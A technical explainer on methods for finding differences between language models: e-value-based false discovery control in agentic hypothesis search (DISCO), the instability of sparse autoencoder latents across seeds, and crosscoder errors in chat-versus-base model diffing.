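A single e-value is weaker evidence than the p-value it came from. For example, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2. But researchers can multiply e-values from successive batches of fresh data, so three batches with p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The product remains a valid e-value even if the researcher looks at it after every batch and stops whenever it seems high enough, because a gambler can't profit on average from fair bets by choosing when to stop.

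The e-BH rule is the version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. With *K* hypotheses and a target false discovery rate α, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which

*k* × (*k*-th largest e-value) / *K* ≥ 1/α.

The researcher then reports the top *k* hypotheses.

With ten hypotheses, a target of 10% and κ = 0.5, the condition becomes *k* × *e* ≥ 100. If all ten have a p-value of 0.001, each e-value is 15.8 and all ten pass, since 10 × 15.8 = 158. If only one has that p-value and the others show no evidence of a difference, nothing passes, since 1 × 15.8 is below 100. Results of this strength pass only if there are at least seven of them. A lone result needs an e-value of 100, or a p-value of 0.000025 from a single batch, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg would accept a lone p-value of 0.01.

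The e-BH rule keeps the average false discovery proportion at or below α, however the hypotheses depend on one another. If the rule reports *R* of the *K* hypotheses, each reported hypothesis has an e-value *e* of at least *K*/(α*R*), so 1/*R* is at most α*e*/*K*. Each false report adds 1/*R* to the false discovery proportion, so the proportion is at most α/*K* times the sum of the e-values of the true nulls. There are at most *K* true nulls, and the e-value of each averages at most 1. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent, so this sum averages at most *K* and the false discovery proportion averages at most α.

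The proof needs *K*, the number of hypotheses, to be fixed in advance. Suppose that every hypothesis in a search is false and the target false discovery rate is 10%, so a lone result passes if its e-value is at least 10*K*. The first hypothesis has a 10% chance of an e-value of 10 and otherwise gets 0. The second has a 5% chance of 20, and the third has a 1 in 30 chance of 30, again with 0 otherwise. Each averages 1, so all three are valid e-values. But if the search stops at its first success and sets *K* to the number of hypotheses tested so far, the chance of a false discovery within the first three hypotheses is 10% + 4.5% + 2.9%, or about 17%.

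A simple remedy is to set *K* to the largest number of hypotheses that the budget allows. The recipe task had 900 queries in batches of 30, so *K* would be 30. However, if the search tests only ten hypotheses, every threshold is three times as high as necessary.

### How DISCO works

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) to use the number of hypotheses actually tested. It works in rounds:

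1. A language model, the selector, either proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one. It sees the earlier hypotheses, how many rounds each has had, and rough labels for the evidence (weak, moderate or strong). It does not see the target model's answers or the exact e-values.
2. In a new hypothesis's first round, another model instance writes down the test before any queries exist. The plan fixes what to measure, the null value, the direction and whether the data are paired, and it stays the same in later rounds.
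3. A separate call with no memory of earlier results writes a batch of new queries. It receives a list of the hypothesis's earlier queries so that it does not repeat them.
4. The target model answers, and an automatic rater or a simple program such as a word counter scores the answers.
5. The agent runs the planned test and converts the p-value into an e-value, which multiplies the hypothesis's running total.
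6. The hypothesis is frozen if its total reaches 50 or it has had three rounds. The search also abandons it if the total falls below 0.99.
7. When the queries run out, the e-BH rule decides which hypotheses to report, with *K* equal to the number tested.

The limited feedback in step 1 makes step 7 possible. Suppose a false hypothesis has reached a total of 40 by luck. A selector given this total could stop proposing new hypotheses, which would keep *K* small and help the false one pass. Rough labels don't distinguish a total of 40 from a total of 2, so the selector's decision to stop cannot depend on the exact total.

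The label still gives away something, and a false hypothesis could reach the freezing limit by luck. The researchers estimate both effects by simulation. In the simplest version of DISCO, the selector learns only whether a total has reached the limit, and the guarantee is

FDR ≤ α × *A* + *K*(max) × *P*,

where *A* is the largest average total of a false hypothesis that has stayed below the limit, *P* is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the limit, and *K*(max) is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. With a target of 0.05, a freezing limit of 200, κ = 0.5 and at most 30 hypotheses, this gives 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006 = 0.052. With a limit of 50 and κ = 0.2, it gives about 0.12. To keep the original target, the researcher runs the final e-BH step at a stricter level.

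The experiments used a guarantee calculated after each run, which can be tighter but fails if any false hypothesis reaches the limit. The estimated chance of a false hypothesis reaching the limit averaged 4.1% on the text tasks and 2.3% on the image tasks.

### What the control costs

With e-BH added, the five existing search methods used half of each query budget to search and half to test the resulting hypotheses on new answers. This reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. The table shows the investigator agent with and without e-BH, and three methods that build e-values into the search. All controlled methods had a target of 10%.

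| Method | True discoveries per run, text | True discoveries per run, image | FDR, text | FDR, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive search, *K* fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Report any e-value of 10 or more | 7.9 | 5.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

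For many uses, the 36% loss is worth accepting for the drop in false discoveries. On the text tasks, the investigator agent reported 7.5 patterns per run, of which 3.5 failed a later check. With e-BH, it reported 3.2 per run, of which only 0.2 failed.

Even with e-BH, the false discovery rate sometimes exceeded its target. Self-report with e-BH had an estimated rate of 0.29 on the handedness task. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too vague to test the same way twice, a problem that a statistical correction cannot fix.

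DISCO made 62% more true discoveries than the search with a fixed *K* on the text tasks and 68% more on the image tasks. But on the symmetry task, where the budget allowed only eight batches, the two methods found about one pattern each.

The DISCO figures average two versions. One gives the selector three labels, and the other gives it exact e-values and summaries of the answers, under a different form of the guarantee. The three-label version gives the selector less information but made more true discoveries on the text tasks, at 8.9 per run compared with 5.3.

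The last row of the table complicates the case for DISCO, because the method there did about as well without correcting for the number of hypotheses. It reports a hypothesis as soon as its e-value reaches 10. This method isn't guaranteed to keep to the target, and it failed to do so in the researchers' simulations, where real patterns were rare. On the actual tasks, the searches seem to have proposed enough real patterns that the missing correction did little harm. A comparison of two nearly identical checkpoints would be closer to the simulations, so the guarantee would matter more.

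### Estimating the false discovery rate by replication

All of these rates are estimates. To check a finding, Madras and colleagues gave its text to a new agent that had no record of the search, and told the agent to try to disprove the claim. The agent wrote 100 new queries and ran one test.

The simplest estimate counts every finding with a new p-value above 0.05 as false. This wrongly counts some small but real effects as false. In the recipe task, the null hypothesis was that the English recipe is shorter 10% of the time. If the true figure for some type of dish were 15%, a test with 100 pairs of recipes would miss the difference more than half the time.

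The researchers therefore relied mainly on Storey's estimator. If a finding is false, its new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of the false findings should have p-values above 0.5. Real effects rarely produce such large p-values. The estimate is

FDP ≈ 2 × (findings with *p* above 0.5) / (all findings), with a maximum of 1.

If three of eight findings have p-values above 0.5, the estimated share of false findings is 75%. The estimate is coarse with so few findings, since a fourth p-value above 0.5 would raise it to 100%. The researchers averaged over repeated runs to reduce this noise.

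The estimate can also be too high. If the truth is the opposite of what a hypothesis claims, the p-value is almost always above 0.5, and the formula counts that finding twice. On the hedging task, the estimated rate for self-report was 1.00, although 0.85 findings per run passed the check, and the simpler estimate was 0.81. For the investigator agent on the text tasks, the simpler estimate was higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.27. Averaged over tasks, the two estimates mostly agree, and both are far above the 10% target for the unchecked methods.

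Madras and colleagues used the same model to search for differences and to check them, so replication could not catch an error that the model made in both steps. For example, if it misjudged which hand a person in a picture was using, it could make the same mistake again and confirm a false pattern. A finding might also depend on how that model tends to phrase its queries. A null comparison of two copies of one model would reduce some of this uncertainty, but the study did not include one.

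DISCO should also work for comparing two models, since it needs only a valid p-value from each fresh batch and its set of tests already includes paired ones. The guarantee would cover randomness in the models' answers, but not differences caused by the training seed.

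## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model

The searches described so far compare what two models write. To compare what happens inside them, a researcher could train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and look for latents that appear in only one of the SAEs. But an SAE's latents depend heavily on its random seed. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents for Pythia 160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

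### Matching two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Shuffling them, while keeping each latent's weights together, doesn't change what the SAE computes. There is therefore no reason to expect latent 500 in one SAE to resemble latent 500 in another, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair the latents before they could count matches.

Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The similarity of two directions *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

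cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. This can differ from giving each latent its nearest neighbour. Suppose two SAEs have two latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total similarity of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.6, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing.

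Because the algorithm gives every latent a partner, however poor the match, the researchers also needed a threshold. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above chance. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, even the closest of a billion random pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.2.

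The Pythia SAEs each had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, and using nearest neighbours instead of the Hungarian algorithm hardly changed the shared fraction. The fraction fell when the SAEs had more latents or used more of them per token, and it rose with longer training. A blog post by EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, gives a shared fraction of about 53%.

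The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another SAE, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are.

### Comparing a model with itself

The 30% overlap reported by Paulo and Belrose gives a rough idea of how many false differences could appear when two models are compared using separately trained SAEs. If two identical copies of Llama 3 8B each had an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained from different seeds, about 92,000 latents would seem to exist only in the first copy, and as many only in the second. This is an inference from the overlap, since Paulo and Belrose did not compare models. If fine-tuning had given the second model 500 truly new latents, they would make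 up only about 0.5% of the latents that seemed unique to it.

Researchers could not reliably weed out false discoveries by reading the latents, because many unmatched latents have a clear meaning. One Pythia latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model correctly identified which passages activated the latent about 87% of the time. The latent's partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who saw the first latent in only one of two models might report that this model had learned more about legal citations.

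Applying one SAE to both models avoids this problem when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, but it can fail when the models come from separate pretraining runs. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m with different pretraining seeds. It measured explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. From the second block onward, an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed the other copies' activations less accurately than always guessing the average activation would.

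Rotating one copy's activations to line up with another's raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The post concludes that the copies have the same features up to a rotation. However, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98 in the same post, so a high score after rotation is weak evidence that the individual features agree.

### How often a latent reappears

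Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured reproducibility for each latent separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, the estimated reappearance probability is

*p* = (other SAEs with a latent whose decoder cosine is at least 0.7) / 95.

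The average was about 0.75. This is also the expected share of one SAE's latents that appear in another, so it can be compared with the 42% on Pythia. The two studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and did not require the encoder directions to match.

Individual latents varied widely around the average. About 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

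To find out how much the unstable latents matter, the researchers removed some latents by setting their coefficients to zero. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable latents reduced explained variance only slightly. When the researchers put the resulting reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing stable latents worsened its next-token predictions much more than removing unstable ones did.

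Stable and unstable latents also responded to different things. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring", as in words that start with "Tor", for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned a phrase, such as "so as to". Using only the descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

These probabilities suggest a stricter rule for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, although the study did not test one. A researcher could report a latent only if it is stable in the first model and missing from several SAEs trained on the second. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, a stable latent would be missing from one new SAE at most about 5% of the time. With roughly 8,500 stable latents, that allows up to about 430 false differences. The chance of being missing from three new SAEs is at most 0.05³,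 or 0.0125%, which allows about one false difference. The rule would miss any real difference that involves unstable latents.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

A latent can fail to reappear even when the new SAE represents the same information. Suppose some of a model's activations lie in a plane, and each SAE has three latents for that plane, with coefficients that cannot be negative. One SAE might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the other might learn 60°, 180° and 300°. The table shows how each SAE would represent three points at distance 1 from the centre.

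| Point | Dictionary A (0°, 120°, 240°) | Dictionary B (60°, 180°, 300°) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 of 0° | 1.00 of 60° and 1.00 of 300° |
| 30° | 1.15 of 0° and 0.58 of 120° | 1.15 of 60° and 0.58 of 300° |
| 60° | 1.00 of 0° and 1.00 of 120° | 1.00 of 60° |

Each dictionary can represent every point in the plane exactly with at most two latents. The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no latent has a match that passes the 0.7 threshold. Matching latents would count all three latents in each dictionary as differences, even though both dictionaries describe the same plane.

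The data determine whether training finds the same dictionary with every seed. If the activations cluster at 0°, 120° and 240°, dictionary A needs one latent per point and dictionary B needs two. Training favours using fewer latents, so it favours A whatever the seed. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, the dictionaries are equally good, and which one training finds depends on the starting weights.

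Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty directions were spread through the whole space and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but together they occupied similar subspaces in different SAEs. (A subspace is a line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions.)

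They found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The main directions among one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for much of the variation among those of another SAE. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

However, the subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents effectively filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain about 59% of a random direction's squared length. Subspaces of that size should therefore overlap by chance, and the agreement is more informative for the first few main directions.

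### Attempts to make SAEs more stable

**Choosing another type of SAE** helps somewhat. The SAEs in the main experiment were of the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token. An older type instead penalises the sum of the coefficients. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the three on GPT-2:

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
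|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on coefficients | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At the same explained variance, JumpReLU had a third as many unstable latents as TopK. The penalty almost eliminated unstable latents, but reaching a similar explained variance took nearly three times as many active latents as with TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable and suggest that its abrupt cutoff may be part of the reason.

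Researchers disagree about TopK. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reached a consistency score of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs and argued that researchers should routinely report consistency. Their score is an average similarity over matched pairs, so it is not comparable to a shared fraction of 42%.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE's explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE. It scored slightly higher on two standard tests of SAE quality and slightly lower on two others.

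A modest number of source SAEs was enough, but this still requires several training runs per model. During the further training, some of the chosen latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction. Pooling could also discard a real change that fine-tuning made to a rarely active latent.

**Aligned training** constrains each latent's encoder direction *e* and decoder direction *d* so that *e* · *d* = 1. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that latents for which this product was near zero tended to have no close match in a second SAE. They therefore let training adjust a free vector *a* and computed the encoder direction as

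*e* = *a* + *d* (1 − *a* · *d*) / |*d*|².

Multiplying both sides by *d* gives *e* · *d* = 1, whatever *a* is. SAEs trained this way on Google's Gemma 2 2B were more similar across seeds than ordinary SAEs throughout training.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge, because the researchers averaged the similarity of nearest neighbours and did not report how many latents passed a threshold. In other tests, aligned training reduced the share of latents that never activate from about 20% to almost none. There is little reason to expect such latents to match anything, so part of the gain may come from having fewer of them. The constraint also does not restrict the decoder directions, so either set of three directions in the plane example could satisfy it.

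**Archetypal SAEs** (Fel et al., 2025) build each decoder direction as a weighted average of representative activations chosen by k-means clustering. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced the method's large apparent gain in consistency to the starting point. Every run in the published setup began with the same decoder directions, taken straight from the k-means clusters.

They gave an ordinary SAE the same starting directions and measured the distance between pairs of trained dictionaries (one minus the average cosine similarity of matched latents). They ran one test on DINOv2, a vision model, and the other on Pythia-160m.

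| SAE | Starting directions | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary SAEs that shared an initialization agreed better than archetypal ones. In a separate experiment, Brzozowski and Chung initialized archetypal SAEs randomly, and the distance between two of them fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while two ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. In these tests, the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. The experiments used only one set of training settings, and the vision test used only pictures of rabbits, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

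Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement. If all activations share a large average component, directions built from them point roughly the same way, whatever else they encode. The average cosine between cluster centres from Pythia fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when the researchers subtracted the mean activation.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two SAEs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where they start out different and converge. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the latents. Starting both SAEs from the same weights could still be useful for comparing two models, because it removes one source of irrelevant differences. But some of the agreement would then come from the starting weights, and a latent could seem common to both models for that reason alone.

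### Noise or a free choice of basis

Unstable latents may be noise that researchers can ignore, and their weak effect on GPT-2 supports this. They may also describe something real that different training runs can represent in different bases, or sets of directions. If so, the information in an unmatched latent should still exist in the other SAE, spread over several latents.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compares SAEs trained with different random seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. An attribution graph records how much a small change in each latent at the earlier layer would change each latent at the later one. Li rewrote one seed's graph in terms of another seed's latents. Matching latents one-to-one recovered 22% of the graph, measured by squared size, while matching each latent to a combination of a few latents from the other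 SAE recovered 57%. Only 20% of the decoder directions closely matched a single direction in the other SAE.

The other dictionary therefore contains much of what one-to-one matching misses, which is hard to explain if the unmatched latents are pure noise. Still, 43% of the graph was missing even with combinations. Li's SAEs were also trained much less than the public ones for the same model, so longer training might have made them agree more.

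The TopK rule hides some of the shared structure. When Li rewrote only the part of the graph that involved active latents, combinations recovered 85%, but just 47% when the other SAE was limited to its own active latents. Most of the loss came from latents just below the cutoff. So two SAEs can represent similar information while different latents are active on the same token.

A third explanation is that a model has more features than one SAE can hold, so SAEs trained from different seeds learn different selections of them. Wider SAEs should then overlap more, but the evidence is mixed. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the number of latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of a Pythia model.

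A free choice of basis explains more of the evidence than noise does, at least for the unstable latents that share a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that it may not explain every unstable latent. When comparing two models, a researcher could drop the unstable latents if they were noise. But if they are one of several descriptions of the same subspace, dropping them could hide a real change there, so it would be better to compare the subspaces.

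Some conclusions do not depend on individual latents. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between SAEs trained with different seeds. But its measure of how localised the networks' causal effects are was stable when the networks themselves were trained with different seeds.

Experiments that remove single latents are more sensitive to the choice of basis. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), Li removed a latent from a vision model, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed if its encoder or decoder cosine was 0.7 or lower. Among these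 pairs, replacing the match with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE produced at most 11 passes in any setting.

This is consistent with a free basis, and the plane example predicts it. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane without having interchangeable latents. At the 60° point, dictionary A uses its latents at 0° and 120°, so removing the first leaves only the second. Dictionary B uses a single latent there, and reweighting it can't remove only the part that points towards 0°.

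Even closely matched latents may not have the same effect. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed the test. Latents with similar directions can be active on different parts of an image, so comparing two models by cosine alone can also miss real differences.

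## Features that seemed to exist only in the chat model

Researchers can avoid matching latents between two SAEs by training a single dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic proposed the crosscoder for this purpose in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They trained one with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the version after pretraining but before it was trained to act as a chatbot. Most latents appeared in both models, but between 4,000 and 5,000 seemed to exist only in the chat model, and a similar number only in the base model.

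A safety reviewer could use a list of latents that exist only in the chat model to see what fine-tuning had added. However, Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the latents on their list. In *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined the same kind of list for Google's Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the listed latents were also present, at least partly, in the base model.

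### One sparse code and two decoders

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations *h*(base) and *h*(chat) at the same layer. For each token, the crosscoder computes one coefficient per latent from both sets of activations:

*f*ⱼ = ReLU(*e*ⱼ(base) · *h*(base) + *e*ⱼ(chat) · *h*(chat) + *b*ⱼ),

where *e*ⱼ(base) and *e*ⱼ(chat) are encoder directions, *b*ⱼ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent also has two decoder directions, which turn the shared coefficients into two reconstructions:

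*ĥ*(base) = Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(base) + *c*(base)

*ĥ*(chat) = Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(chat) + *c*(chat),

where *c*(base) and *c*(chat) are constants. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero:

loss = |*h*(base) − *ĥ*(base)|² + |*h*(chat) − *ĥ*(chat)|² + λ Σ *f*ⱼ (|*d*ⱼ(base)| + |*d*ⱼ(chat)|).

This is called an L1 penalty because it adds up sizes without squaring them. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction reduces no error and still adds to the penalty, so training shrinks that direction to zero. The length, or norm, of the two directions should therefore reveal which model uses the latent. Minder and colleagues write the comparison as a relative norm:

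Δ = ½ × [(|*d*(chat)| − |*d*(base)|) / (the larger of the two norms) + 1].

A latent's Δ is 0 if its chat direction has zero length, 0.5 if its chat and base directions are equally long, and 1 if its base direction has zero length. Latents count as base-only if Δ is from 0 to 0.1, shared if it is from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only if it is from 0.9 to 1. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

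Lindsey and colleagues saw three clear groups when they plotted the relative norms. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024). Of the 16,384 latents, about 225 were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model.

The crosscoder's penalty can produce clear groups of latents even without a real division between the models. The penalty uses the sum of the norms of a latent's base and chat directions. Suppose the chat direction has length 1. Lengthening the base direction from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty instead used the norm of both directions joined into one long list, it would rise only from 1 to √1.01, or by about 0.005. The crosscoder's penalty therefore pushes short directions toward zero much harder. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights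 on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joined norm does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

A concept that only the chat model uses should have a base direction of zero. But Minder and colleagues identified two ways a concept present in both models can also end up with a base direction of zero.

### Complete shrinkage

The first error, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose that whenever some concept is present, it contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations along a certain direction and 0.3 to the base model's. One latent with a coefficient of 1 represents it, and λ is 0.8. If the latent's base direction has length *b*, the base model's part of the loss is

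(0.3 − *b*)² + 0.8*b* = 0.09 + 0.2*b* + *b*².

This is lowest when *b* is zero. Storing the concept in full would remove 0.09 of squared error but add 0.24 of penalty. For the chat model, the same calculation gives a direction of length 0.6, so the relative norm is 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. The true strengths of 1.0 and 0.3 would give a relative norm of 0.85, which is below the cut-off.

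In general, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from each length but never reduces it below zero. In this example, any concept with a strength below 0.4 in the base model would disappear from that model's reconstruction. The missing 0.3 remains in the base model's reconstruction error, where researchers can look for it.

### Latent decoupling

The second error, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction with a strength of 1, but not always on the same tokens. Of 120 tokens, the concept is present in both models on 80, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on 20.

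The clearest description would use three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. A crosscoder could also use just two, with a chat-only latent representing the concept wherever it occurs in the chat model and a base-only latent doing the same for the base model. The table omits the factor λ from the penalty.

| Where the concept is present | Tokens | Three latents: active per token | Three latents: penalty per token | Two latents: active per token | Two latents: penalty per token |
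|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 80 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same penalty, so the loss does not favor the clearer one. The two-latent solution also leaves room in the dictionary for another concept. But its "chat-only" latent is active on 100 tokens, and the base model also represents the concept on 80 of them.

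Minder and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma. They identified 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent in which the chat-only latent's chat direction and the base-only latent's base direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. In others, their activations overlapped substantially, as expected from the two-latent solution.

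### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both errors. For each supposedly chat-only latent, it measures how much of the latent's chat direction is present in each model on the tokens where the latent is active.

Let *f*ᵢ be the latent's coefficient on token *i*, *d* its chat direction, and *y*ᵢ the activations to be explained. The method finds the factor β that brings β*f*ᵢ*d* closest to *y*ᵢ over all tokens, which means minimising

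Σ |β*f*ᵢ*d* − *y*ᵢ|² = β²|*d*|² Σ *f*ᵢ² − 2β Σ *f*ᵢ(*d* · *y*ᵢ) + Σ |*y*ᵢ|².

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ *f*ᵢ(*d* · *y*ᵢ) / (|*d*|² Σ *f*ᵢ²).

The formula becomes simpler if the coefficient is always 0 or 1 and *d* has length 1. Then β is the average amount of *d* in the target over the tokens where the latent is active. If the concept has strength α whenever it is present,

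β = α × (share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present).

The method calculates β for two kinds of target in each model and divides the base value by the chat value.

For the **error ratio**, the target is what remains of a model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. The chat model's remainder still contains the latent's own contribution. If a concept is new in the chat model, the base model's remainder should contain nothing along *d*, so the ratio should be near 0. In the shrinkage example, the base remainder contains 0.3 of the concept and the chat remainder contains 1.0, so the ratio is 0.3.

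The **reconstruction ratio** uses the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model as its target. In the decoupling example, the base-only latent puts the concept into the base reconstruction on 80 of the 100 tokens where the chat-only latent is active, so the ratio is 0.8. The error ratio would miss this case because the base reconstruction has no error.

Minder and colleagues classify a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because other latents often point partly in the same direction as *d*, which raises the reconstruction ratio even for a new concept.

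### How many chat-only latents passed

Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chatbot conversations. The crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. Classified by relative norm, 3,176 latents were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only and 53,569 were shared. The team then calculated the ratios over 50 million tokens.

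The paper shows the chat-specific latents in a histogram, and the rankings in its appendix put their number at no more than about 400 of the 3,176, or 13%. The 404th-lowest error ratio was 0.197, so only about 400 latents can have been below 0.2. Some of these failed the other test, on the reconstruction ratio, including the one ranked 404th, which had a ratio of 0.590.

By this standard, at least 87% of the chat-only labels were false. The appendix uses a more lenient standard, which counts a label as false if the ratio is above 0.6. That applies to 2,132 latents (67.1%). Another more lenient standard counts a label as false if the latent's reconstruction ratio is within the middle 95% of those for shared latents, which was true of only 18% of the chat-only latents.

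The figures differ so much because many of the latents are present in both models, but to different degrees. A latent with an error ratio of 0.3 marks a difference, since the base model has less of the concept. But fine-tuning didn't create the concept, so the stricter standard is better for deciding which concepts are new.

Looking at what the latents respond to would not reliably expose the ones falsely identified as chat-only. The latent ranked 404th responded to sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer. It was active when a user asked for the model's opinion of war but not when the user asked about flowers. The reconstruction ratio indicates that a good part of this latent was already in the base model's reconstruction, even though it seems like something a chatbot would learn in fine-tuning.

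The relative norm was also a poor guide within the chat-only group. Minder and colleagues describe four latents from this crosscoder with error ratios below 0.1 and reconstruction ratios of 0.3 or less. One was active when users asked for information beyond the model's knowledge, and another when they asked about Gemma itself. All four ranked below 2,500th by relative norm among the group's 3,176 latents.

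The same problems appeared in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently. Minder and colleagues tested its 265 chat-only latents and found that 17.7% had reconstruction ratios in the middle 95% of the shared range. The error ratios were even higher than in their own crosscoder.

### Replacing the penalty with a fixed number of latents

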